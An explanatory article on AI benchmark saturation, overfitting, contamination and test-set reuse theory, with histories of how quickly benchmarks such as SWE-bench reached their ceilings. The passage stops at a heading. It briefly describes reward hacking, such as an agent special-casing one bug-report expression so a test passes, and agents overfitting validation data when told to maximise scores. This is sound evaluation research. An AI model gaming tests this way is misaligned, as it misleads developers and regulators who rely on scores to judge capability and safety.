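# Benchmark saturation and overfitting in AI evaluation, and whether agent benchmarks wear out faster

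## What benchmarks measure and how they stop being informative

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, for comparing AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, mathematics problems, bugs to fix in real software or errands on a simulated website. Developers publish scores when they release a new model, and customers, researchers and regulators use those scores as evidence of what the model can do.

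Benchmarks tend to become less informative as they age. MMLU, a collection of questions on 57 subjects, was released in 2020 as a difficult test of expert-level knowledge. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), models now come close to human performance on it but still fail on knowledge tasks that are new to them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that benchmarks that their makers expected to stay hard for years can saturate within months of release.

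People may say a benchmark has "worn out" when it has any of several faults, each of which needs its own check. Knowing what goes into a score helps to tell these faults apart.

### One coding task from start to finish

SWE-bench is a benchmark for agents, which are models that work over many steps with tools such as a terminal or a browser. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from 2,294 problems in 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each problem starts from an "issue", a user's bug report or feature request, that the project's programmers had already resolved.

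OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents a subset of 500 problems that software developers had checked. It gives an example of a task for an agent, in which a user of SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, reports that the function kernS crashes on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1) because it reads the variable "kern" before giving it a value.

1. The evaluation harness, which is the software that sets up tasks, runs the agent and computes its score, prepares a copy of SymPy from before the fix and hands over the text of the issue.
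2. The scaffold, the software around a model that lets it act as an agent, passes the text to the model. The model replies with a command, say to open a file or run the failing example. The scaffold carries out the command and returns the output, and this repeats until the model has finished editing the code.
3. The harness runs the verifier, meaning the tests, script or judge that decides whether a task was a success. Here it consists of tests from the project itself. One test, which failed before the programmers' own fix and passed after it, checks that kernS now handles the user's expression. Other tests passed both before and after the fix, and they catch an edit that breaks something else.
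4. If all the tests pass, the agent gets credit for the task. A single failure means no credit.

The agent never sees the tests. Most tasks are also larger than this one appears. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the project has 438,000 lines of code, and the programmers' own fix changes 33 lines. When Jimenez and colleagues first ran the benchmark, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues.

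In that first test, a keyword search picked some files and the model wrote its fix in one go, without an agent in today's sense. It soon became clear how much the scaffold matters. OpenAI points out that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a 300-task version of the benchmark with an early search-based scaffold and 28.3% on the same tasks with a later one called CodeR. A score on an agent benchmark therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, which is why the SWE-bench website keeps a separate ranking for comparing the language models themselves.

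### From many results to one number

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that a system passes, so a system that passes 400 of 500 tasks scores 80%. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger supply of similar tasks, the standard error of a score *s* on *n* tasks is √(*s*(1−*s*)/*n*), or about 1.8 percentage points in this example. If a second system scores 82%, the difference could be due to chance. The gap would need to be around 5 points to make chance an unlikely explanation, or somewhat less if the two systems are compared task by task. A benchmark's discriminating power is how well it separates systems that differ in the ability it is meant to measure.

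An average also discards information about which problems a model solved. In one setting, Jimenez and colleagues gave each model exactly the files that the real fix had changed. Claude 2 resolved 110 issues and SWE-Llama 13b, a smaller model they had trained for the purpose, resolved 91. Although these totals were close, Claude 2 solved only 42% of the issues that SWE-Llama solved.

Agent benchmarks are also harder to interpret because agents behave differently from run to run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt, which has only about a 42% chance of succeeding on three attempts in a row. The same agent will therefore score very differently on a benchmark that counts the best of several attempts than on one that requires every attempt to succeed.

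### What rests on the number

Buyers and product teams use benchmark scores to choose a model, though they trust them less than the publicity would suggest. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided against using them. Interviewees could rule a model out because of a low score, but would not necessarily deploy one with a high score. Product and policy staff often found even their own internal benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions. The sample was small and partly recruited through participants' contacts, so the study shows how some practitioners reason but not how common each habit is.

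Developers rely on evaluations when they decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that benchmark results inform the company's deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 System Card* (2026) concludes from pre-release evaluations and the company's safeguards that catastrophic risks from deploying the model remain low.

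European Union law also uses benchmarks to classify models. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the rule as of July 2026 puts a general-purpose model in the "systemic risk" class if it has high-impact capabilities, which regulators are to judge with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks". The law also presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so benchmarks are not the only criterion. One proposal in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the EU's Joint Research Centre published, would identify these models by combining scores from a range of existing benchmarks into a compact measure of capability.

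A benchmark does not stop being useful for all these purposes at once. A buyer who wants to rank the leading systems can no longer do so once their scores tie. But a regulator who only needs to know whether a model has passed some threshold might be able to use the same benchmark for years, provided the score accurately reflects the model's ability.

### Five conditions that people confuse

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer distinguish the best systems because their scores are all close to its practical ceiling. That ceiling is often below 100%, because every system may fail a task whose test is faulty. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as a statistical tie among the top scores, close to the ceiling, and introduces an index of saturation based on the spread of those scores. The definition excludes human performance because models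 can reach human level and still differ measurably.

A benchmark has stagnated if the top systems tie well below the ceiling, but stagnation can end. In slides on the same study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) say a change in how models work ended it for the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles.

Saturation and stagnation describe the pattern of scores across several systems, whether or not those scores are accurate. Adaptive overfitting, training contamination and reward hacking can each inflate a single system's score relative to its ability.

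Adaptive overfitting occurs when scores rise faster than real ability because developers based design choices on results from the same test. An honest team that tries forty versions of a prompt and keeps the one with the best benchmark score has selected partly for luck on those tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes the benchmark as leaking information into development decisions, even when no task has entered the training data.

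Training contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test tasks or their answers. SWE-bench is vulnerable because its issues and their solutions are public. OpenAI warned of likely contamination when it released the Verified subset in 2024, and by February 2026 it described the subset as "increasingly contaminated" in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. A related fault, runtime leakage, occurs when an agent finds the answer in its environment or on the web during the test, even if the model had learned nothing about the task beforehand.

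Reward hacking means getting credit from the scoring rule without doing the intended task. In the SymPy example, an agent could add a line to kernS that recognises the one expression in the user's report and returns the expected formula. The new test would pass, but the function could still crash on similar expressions.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 coding tasks, 25 of which have faulty tests that no solution can pass, so the highest possible score is 95%. The organisers also have a second set of 500 tasks with the same mix of difficulty and faults. They keep this held-out set away from developers and out of training, and use it only for a final check.

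| Condition | Top five public scores (%) | Leader's held-out score (%) | Observation that identifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 94, 93, 93, 92, 92 | 93 | The top systems tie, 1 to 3 points below the ceiling |
| Stagnation | 61, 60, 60, 59, 59 | 60 | The top systems tie, with more than 30 points of solvable tasks left |
| Adaptive overfitting | 80, 74, 70, 65, 61 | 68 | Tuning the scaffold lifted the public score from 66 to 80 and the held-out score only from 66 to 68 |
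| Training contamination | 80, 74, 70, 65, 61 | 68 | The leader scores 88 on public tasks older than its training cutoff and 68 on newer ones |
| Reward hacking | 80, 74, 70, 65, 61 | 80 | Engineers who read the leader's solutions find that only 68% of the tasks are really solved |

Adaptive overfitting, training contamination and reward hacking all produce the same public leaderboard here, and in each case the top-ranked system can actually do 68% of the tasks. The held-out set reveals overfitting and contamination but not reward hacking, because the same weak verifier grades the held-out tasks and the same trick works on them.

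Task dates help separate overfitting from contamination. A system tuned on all 500 public tasks should do about equally well on old and new ones, while a contaminated model should do better on tasks that existed when its training data was collected. Jimenez and colleagues ran a check like this in 2023 and found that Claude 2 resolved 4.87% of issues from before that year and 4.23% of later ones, which they took as a promising sign. But with scores so low, the comparison could hardly have detected moderate contamination, and later models trained on far more recent data.

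Several of these conditions can affect a benchmark at once. For instance, the top systems may have reached the ceiling because of contamination, in which case the benchmark is saturated even though the systems have not mastered the tasks.

### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues treat saturation as neutral in itself. When many systems score near the maximum on a valid benchmark of a clearly defined ability, the problem is solved and researchers can move on.

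Some tests, such as regression suites, are meant to be saturated. A regression suite is a set of tasks that a system already passes. Developers rerun it to catch new faults and want the score to stay near 100%, so a drop is a useful warning even though the suite is no use for ranking systems. Anthropic describes how tasks that once measured whether an agent could do something at all "graduate" into such a suite.

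Saturation becomes a problem when systems still differ in ability but their scores no longer reflect it. On the invented benchmark, a system that improves from 90% to 94% cuts its failures on solvable tasks from 25 to 5, a fivefold reduction that appears on the leaderboard as a gain of 4 points. Anthropic reports that Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's tests of single-step coding missed the model's gains on longer and more complex work. Qodo then built a new set of agent tests.

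A full score on a test of dangerous abilities is worrying for two reasons: the model can do everything on the test, and it is unknown how much more it can do. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* quotes the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, a model that scored about 100% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, when it had 30 attempts at each task. Anthropic concluded that it could "no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression" in that field. Akhtar and Reuel regard saturation on a test with known flaws as the worst case, because people may believe that a question about a capability is settled when the test never properly measured that capability.

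### Goodhart's law

The usual explanation for why benchmarks decay is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, reprinted as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody relies on it for control. The familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was that the more people expect every student to get a good degree, the less a degree distinguishes one student from another. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the idea to AI, arguing that a benchmark is valid only while its scores correlate with the underlying ability, and that training on its items, reporting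 results selectively and tuning towards raters' preferences all weaken that correlation.

The law gives the direction of the effect but not its rate, and the effect may be small in a given case. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested for it by estimating each model's ability twice, once from benchmarks on which leading developers had published results and once from the other benchmarks. If developers had been optimising for the first group, models should have looked stronger on it. The difference between the two estimates was not much larger than the difference between two random halves of the benchmarks. This is evidence against the general claim that published scores are mostly inflated. The test is crude, however, because publishing a result on a benchmark is not the same as optimising for it, and inflation common to both groups would not show up in the difference.

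### The claim about agents

Many people who build or study agents suspect that agent evaluations become uninformative faster than older kinds of test, partly because agents are used in real products. The claim about speed and the claim about its cause need different evidence.

The claim that agent benchmarks wear out faster means that they become uninformative sooner after release than benchmarks in which a model answers a single question. A fast rise in scores is not enough to show this, because scores would also rise quickly if agents had simply become much better at the tasks. For example, OpenAI reports that the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, but much of that rise could reflect better programming. Testing the claim requires comparing agent benchmarks with other benchmarks of similar age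 and initial difficulty. The claim would be supported if the agent benchmarks stopped distinguishing between models sooner, or if their scores became inaccurate measures of real ability sooner.

The proposed cause is the production feedback loop, in which developers turn a deployed system's failures into test cases, change the system to pass them, and release the result. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures and notes that automated tests can run on every change to the code. Adaptive overfitting seems likely when developers check results on so few tasks so often.

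However, the loop acts directly on a company's own tests, and it is less clear how it would wear out a public benchmark that the company does not use for daily tuning. Agent benchmarks might also wear out quickly for reasons unrelated to products, such as weak verifiers, answers the agent can access, or a small number of tasks. Evidence for the causal claim would have to show that the gap between a team's scores on its own tests and its scores on held-out tasks grows with each pass through the loop, while the underlying model stays the same.

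## The theory of reusing a test set

A benchmark score has two parts. One is the system's true accuracy, meaning the share it would pass of all tasks of that kind. The other is an error that depends on which tasks happened to end up in the test. If developers build a system without seeing any results from the test, the error is about as likely to raise the score as to lower it. That changes once results guide the design, which is how adaptive overfitting arises:

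1. A team runs several variants of its system on the test and keeps the best, whose score is partly luck.
2. The team bases its next variants on the winner, which carries over anything that suited those particular tasks.
3. It runs the new variants on the same test. The tasks are no longer a fresh sample, because earlier results on them shaped the new variants, and more luck can build up with every round.

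Developers can overfit to a hidden test set even if they see only their scores, as Allouah and Duchi note in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026). Statisticians call the study of this problem adaptive data analysis. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) illustrates it with Freedman's paradox, in which an analyst picks the variables that look related to an outcome and then runs a standard significance test on the same data. The test finds significance too often because it doesn't account for how the analyst chose the variables.

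### How much luck is in the best score

Suppose a team tests 100 variants of an agent, each with a true accuracy of 80%. On 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 100 scores is on average 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the best variant scores about 84.5%, an apparent gain of 4.5 points although nothing has improved. On 50 tasks, the standard error is 5.7 points, and the best variant scores about 14 points above its true accuracy.

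| Tasks in the test | Standard error (points) | Excess in the best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 50 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 14 | 18 |

These figures come from a normal approximation, which gives values that are too high for very short tests because no score can exceed 100%. An exact calculation for the best of 100 scores on a 50-task test gives about 13 points.

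Real variants do not have independent errors, because they are all scored on the same test. If it happens to contain many easy tasks, every score goes up. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) explains that this shared error cancels out when a team picks the highest-scoring variant, so only the errors that differ between variants can inflate the winner's score. If the errors of any two variants have correlation ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1−ρ). For 100 near-identical prompts with a correlation of 0.9, that cuts 4.5 points to 1.4, and 14 points to about 4.5.

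Variants may also differ in ability, in which case part of the winner's lead is real. According to *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), the best variant's measured gain exceeds its real gain on a fresh set of tasks by (1−h²)σκ. Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is the number of standard deviations by which the best score is expected to exceed the average, which is 2.5 for 100 variants. If real ability varies as much as measurement error on 500 tasks, then σ is 2.5 points and h² is one half. The best of 100 variants then appears to be 6.3 points above average but is really about 3.2 points above.

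The same analysis applies to a loop that accepts any change with a positive measured effect. If a change lowers true performance by one point and the test measures its effect with a standard error of one point, the change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. When it does, the apparent gain averages half a point. A team that tries many useless changes can therefore see its measured score rise while the system gets worse.

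How much this bias matters depends on how close the competitors are. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves that the bias accumulates while systems are closely matched and becomes negligible once one has a clear lead. *Winning by Peeking* examines a case with narrow margins. Orcetra, a tool that chooses and tunes models automatically, reported the best of several test-set scores. On 78% of datasets, its gap to the best competitor was smaller than the inflation this selection could produce. That inflation is an upper bound, so the comparison does not prove that Orcetra won by luck, but the published scores cannot rule it out.

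### From a fixed list to adaptive choices

Let *n* be the number of tasks in a test and *k* the number of systems that take it. If the developers settle on all *k* systems before seeing any results, a standard argument limits the damage. For a single system, the chance that the score misses the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²*n*). The chance that any of *k* systems misses by that much is at most *k* times as large. Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

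ε = √(ln(2*k*/δ) / 2*n*),

which grows like √(log *k* / *n*). With 500 tasks and 95% confidence, the guarantee is 9.1 points for 100 systems and 11.4 points for 10,000. A hundred times as many systems costs little over 2 points. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, prove that no way of estimating the scores can improve on this rate in the worst case.

The argument fails when the team uses earlier scores to choose what to build next, because the list of systems then depends on the test. It still works if we count every system the team might have submitted. A score on *n* tasks can take *n*+1 values, and each value might lead to a different next design, so after *k* rounds there are up to (*n*+1)^(*k*−1) possible systems, as Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) explain in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. The logarithm of that number is roughly *k* log *n*, which gives an error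 of about √(*k*/*n*) in the formula, apart from a logarithmic factor. The error therefore depends on the number of submissions itself rather than only on its logarithm.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that reaches the rate, so the rate is not just an artefact of a cautious proof. The attack works on a competition with yes-or-no answers, where the organiser hides the answers and scores each submission.

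1. Submit *k* random lists of answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer among the lists kept, and submit the result.

With 4,000 questions, a list that beats 50% by luck gets about 50.6% of them right on average. The majority vote adds up these small advantages. After 1,000 random lists, of which about half are kept, the final submission should score around 61%, though it should still get only about 50% on questions outside the scored set. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 scored labels, the leaderboard of the competition platform Kaggle, which reports nearly exact scores, soon became badly biased.

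An honest analyst can make the same mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 variables and a yes-or-no label, all random, so that no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data. Their simulated analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in the training data and in 10,000 held-out examples, then combined the 500 strongest. The classifier scored over 63% on both sets. The held-out score was misleading because the analyst had already used those examples to check each variable, a step that looks like good practice.

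### Rationing the feedback

The remedy that Dwork and colleagues propose is a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. The analyst can do anything with the training data but reaches the hidden data only through an algorithm:

1. The algorithm computes the system's score on the training data and on the hidden data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, plus some random noise, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the system has not noticeably overfitted.
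3. Otherwise it returns the hidden score with noise added, and subtracts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

On a benchmark with public and hidden tasks, a developer whose system passes 80% of the public tasks and 79% of the hidden ones would get back 80%. If the hidden score were 68%, the developer would get back a number close to 68%, and the query would use up one unit of budget.

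The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for limiting how much any single data point influences an output. With each hidden example's influence limited, the analyst cannot learn enough from the answers to overfit. The hidden set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of queries, and roughly with the square root of the budget, to keep every answer within a given distance of the truth. An analyst who rarely overfits can therefore make a very large number of queries.

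With the constants in the proof, the theorem requires about 70 million hidden examples to answer 1,000 queries within 5 points at 95% confidence, given a budget of 10. Dwork and colleagues do not intend those settings for direct use. In their simulation they used looser ones with 10,000 examples, and the method still prevented overfitting. When they planted 20 informative variables, it also let the analyst find a good classifier.

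Blum and Hardt's Ladder tracks only the best score so far, instead of trying to score every submission accurately. The organiser chooses a step size, say 2 points. If a submission beats the best displayed score by more than the step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise, it shows the old best again. With a 2-point step, the displayed score can rise at most about 50 times, however many submissions arrive, so submitters get little feedback to exploit in later designs. Under the majority-vote attack, each new record also makes the next one less likely.

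The displayed best score stays within about (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3) of the true best, whatever strategy the participants use. The table compares this rate with the other two, leaving out constants and minor factors.

| Setting | Worst-case error | Effect of going from 100 to 10,000 systems | Tasks needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems fixed in advance, exact scores | √(log *k* / *n*) | 1.4 times the error | 4 times as many |
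| Adaptive choices, exact scores | √(*k* / *n*) | 10 times the error | 4 times as many |
| Adaptive choices, Ladder | (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3) | 1.3 times the error | 8 times as many |

The drawback is that a developer who falls short doesn't learn how close the attempt was, and real improvements smaller than the step go unrecorded. Blum and Hardt also offer a version without a fixed step, in which a submission must beat the previous best by one standard error of the difference. When they replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition through it, the ranking barely changed. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds randomness to the algorithm, so the error shrinks with *n*^0.4 instead of the cube root of *n*. One weakness is that a participant with several accounts gets several sets of feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples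 needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### Why practice is often kinder than the worst case

Popular benchmarks have stayed useful for longer than they would have if √(*k*/*n*) described ordinary research. Models that did better on the original test for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, also did better on a new one, and *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* reports little evidence of serious overfitting in Kaggle competitions.

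One reason is that models resemble each other. Mania and colleagues compared all 2,145 pairs of 66 ImageNet models and measured how often both models in a pair were right or both wrong on the same image. The average was 85%, compared with the 62% expected if models with the same accuracies made independent mistakes. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between the errors, which would reduce the 4.5-point excess in the 500-task example to about 2.9 points. Under the standard guarantee, about 257,000 models chosen in advance can be evaluated on the 50,000-image test with every score within 1 point of the truth. Accounting for similarity quadruples that number. Mania and colleagues also found high similarity among models from an automated search that used earlier results to choose later designs. They left open whether the pattern extends beyond image classification.

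Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, show that the worst-case bias shrinks as a classification task gets more classes, because the score of a random guess then reveals less about the correct answers. The bias may be smaller still for agents that have to write a working program, since there are many more possible answers and nobody could run the majority-vote attack on random programs. But this is an argument by analogy, since the theorem covers classification.

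Researchers may also protect a test set without meaning to. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who look only for clear improvements over the previous best are in effect running the Ladder by hand. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested how much feedback a search needs, using AI agents that develop machine-learning models. In one condition, the agents received one bit of feedback per attempt, which told them whether it beat the running best. Across eight datasets, they did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. Bertran and colleagues also had a second agent rebuild the winning models from the training data and a description of 32 tokens (short pieces of text), and the rebuilt models kept most of the original performance. A description that short can hold little information about the quirks of a particular test set.

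The Ladder explanation has a limit, however, because it assumes there is only one ranking. Many current benchmarks report results by category, and users also care about cost or safety. A submission that is no record overall can still be the best under some weighting of these criteria, and each such result gives developers something to build on. Allouah and Duchi prove that, with a fixed number of criteria, the test size needed to track the best systems grows with log *k*. Once the number of criteria itself reaches the order of log *k*, the test size has to grow with √*k*, as it does for the best methods of scoring every submission accurately. (A leaderboard that publishes exact scores does worse, and needs a test that grows in proportion to *k*.)

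They also attacked stored results from four language-model benchmarks. Each fake submission was a "router" that sent each question at random to one of two real models, and a final router combined the promising ones by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed only new overall records, the final router came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks. When it also showed category scores for every submission that no earlier one had beaten in every category, the rate was 95.2%. On HELM Lite, one of the four benchmarks, the rate rose from 0.8% to 99.2%. These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

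Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured a much more ordinary form of misuse. They trained 36,000 models on five small image and text benchmarks. For hyperparameters such as the learning rate, they picked the best of 30 random settings, using either separate validation data or the test set itself. Tuning on the test set raised average accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 and by 0.2 to 2.8 points on the others. When every model was tuned this way, the rankings hardly changed. Two pairs of neighbours swapped places, and both pairs were too close to separate anyway. When only one model was tuned on the test set, it overtook a rival in 18 of 40 cases. A leaderboard can therefore have a sound ranking despite inflated scores, provided everyone has tuned about equally hard. Random search doesn't use earlier results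 to choose new settings, so a developer who does might overfit more.

### What sets the speed of decay

Test size matters under every assumption. Cutting a test from 500 tasks to 50 makes the error from chance about three times as large, even if no one has tuned a system to the test. Scores on small in-house agent tests are therefore particularly unreliable.

The effect of testing more often depends on what a team does with the results. Suppose it runs 20 variants a week on 500 tasks. If each is an independent attempt at the same true accuracy, the best score is 4.5 points too high after five weeks and 5.8 points too high after a year, so most of the error appears early. If the team instead exploited the feedback as fully as the worst case allows, the error would more than triple between those two dates, unless it reached its maximum first. Whether each run draws on what earlier runs revealed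 about the tasks therefore matters more than how often the team tests, and constant rerunning by agent developers does not by itself show that their tests decay quickly.

How much a run can reveal depends on what the developer sees. The Ladder's one-bit version gives only a yes or no. An exact score on 500 tasks can take 501 values, which is about 9 bits. A list of which tasks passed contains up to 500 bits, and agent developers usually also read the full record of what the agent did. In the competition with yes-or-no answers, item-by-item results would reveal every answer after one submission. The √(*k*/*n*) rate assumes that developers see only total scores, so it is not an upper limit for a team that studies individual failures.

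A test set decays fastest when its results enter training. Fregonara and colleagues found that choosing among 30 settings raised their models' scores by less than 3 points on average, but training the same models directly on the test data raised their accuracy on it to between 98.9% and 100%. Bertran and colleagues saw a similar change when they gave their research agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data.

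## How quickly public benchmarks have reached their ceilings

The theory of test reuse explains why a benchmark might wear out quickly or slowly, but only published scores show how long real benchmarks have lasted. These scores are observational data, so a fast rise alone is not enough to identify its cause.

Comparing how quickly benchmarks reached their ceilings requires a single rule for when a score is near the ceiling. A simple rule is to set the threshold at 90% and count the months from a benchmark's public release to the first published score at or above it. Akhtar and colleagues instead checked 60 benchmarks for a statistical tie among the top systems. The 90% rule is cruder, but old leaderboards seldom contain the data needed to check for a tie.

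### Tests that ask for a single answer

The ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, began in 2010. Programs made five guesses per photograph and were marked right if one of them was correct. The winning entry was right 71.8% of the time in 2010, 84.7% in 2012 and 93.3% in 2014. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015) reports that a trained person who labelled 1,500 of the images was right 94.9% of the time. Programs passed that level in 2015. The contest ended in 2017, and no single test replaced it. Researchers still use ImageNet with a stricter rule of one guess per image, and the best scores under that rule reached about 91% in 2022.

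GLUE, a set of nine tests of English comprehension, appeared in April 2018 with a best score of about 70, compared with 87.1 for people. Models passed the human score by June 2019 and reached 90 that December. In May 2019, many of the same researchers released a replacement, SuperGLUE, which kept two of the old tests and added six harder ones. The best score at release was 71.5, compared with 89.8 for people, and Microsoft's DeBERTa model scored 90.3 in January 2021. Both benchmarks took 20 months from release for a model to reach 90.

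SuperGLUE had no direct successor, and developers turned to broader exams such as MMLU. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in September 2020. Guessing would have scored 25%, and MMLU's creators estimated expert performance at 89.8%. Google's Gemini Ultra reached 90.0% in December 2023, with 32 sampled answers per question. MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten answer options instead of four, followed in June 2024, when the best model scored 72.6%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) uses published scores collected in August 2026 and lists Claude Opus 5 at 91.6% on MMLU-Pro. None of the four frontier developers it covers still reported scores on the original MMLU.

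GSM8K consists of 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. OpenAI's best method solved about 55% of the test problems in October 2021, and GPT-4 solved 92% in March 2023. Nobody published a human score, but the makers expected a bright middle-school pupil to be able to solve every problem. Developers moved on to competition mathematics, including MATH-500, but Agarwal and Jain found that the frontier developers had stopped reporting that test too. Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, scores 98.6% on MATH-500, though it trails the frontier by about 15 points on harder science questions.

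HumanEval asks a model to write 164 short Python functions. OpenAI's Codex got 28.8% right in July 2021, and GPT-4o got 90.2% in May 2024. This benchmark also has no human score. A scaffold called Reflexion, which let GPT-4 run tests and revise its code, had already reached 91% in 2023, so the choice of scaffold alone changes the date of saturation by many months. HumanEval+ replaced HumanEval and added far more tests to each problem.

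Models took two years to reach 90% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions from November 2023. People with doctorates in the relevant fields scored about 70% in a test by OpenAI. *AI capabilities over past year*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists scores of 35% for Claude 2, 47% for Claude 3 Opus (February 2024), 60% for o1-mini (September 2024), and 87% for Grok 4 (July 2025). Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed 90% four months after Grok 4's result, and the best score in Agarwal and Jain's survey is 94.1%.

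Some tests have lasted much longer. ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the grid puzzles, came out in November 2019, and no system reached 90% until December 2025. Scores were very low for most of that time, however, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that a test every model fails is as uninformative as one every model passes, so models are only comparable while they score in the middle. The best scores on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, rose much faster, from below 5% at its release in March 2025 to 92.5% by August 2026.

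In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) gathered results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. A large fraction quickly approached saturation. Many others never came into wide use, and progress often came in sudden bursts after a quiet period. A flat curve in this data doesn't always mean saturation, because results also stop improving when researchers lose interest in a benchmark. Still, the study makes it unlikely that only the best-known benchmarks saturate quickly. It is also unlikely that fast saturation began with agents, since nearly all of the study's data is older than the agent benchmarks in use today.

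*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* follows models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google across reasoning tests. It attributes the constant need for new benchmarks both to better models and to test questions that probably ended up in training data. Score histories alone don't show how much each contributed.

### SWE-bench and OSWorld

When SWE-bench began in October 2023, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of its real software issues. The benchmark was so hard that small differences between models barely showed in their scores. The best agents had reached about 20% when OpenAI released the Verified subset in August 2024.

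The subset itself made scores jump. GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the Verified ones with the same scaffold, because the developers who checked the tasks had removed many that were unclear or unfairly graded. Later scores on the subset come from the model makers' own announcements:

| Date | Model | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2 |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 49.0 |
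| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 |

Scores rose by about 40 points in the first nine months and by 8 in the next six. In an August 2025 comment on tdo's forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025), Aaron Staley noted that the best score was about 75%, while the scenario *AI 2027* had forecast 85% by the end of that month. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using the benchmark because of faulty tests and contamination, so part of the slowdown may have come from tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass.

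OSWorld tests whether an agent can look at the screen and use the mouse and keyboard of an ordinary computer to complete 369 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. In April 2024 the best model completed 12.2% of them and people completed 72.4%. OpenAI's computer-using agent reached 38.1% in January 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 61.4% that September, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 72.7% in February 2026, about the same as people. The organisers repaired many tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after then are not strictly comparable.

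### CORE-Bench after its accuracy saturated

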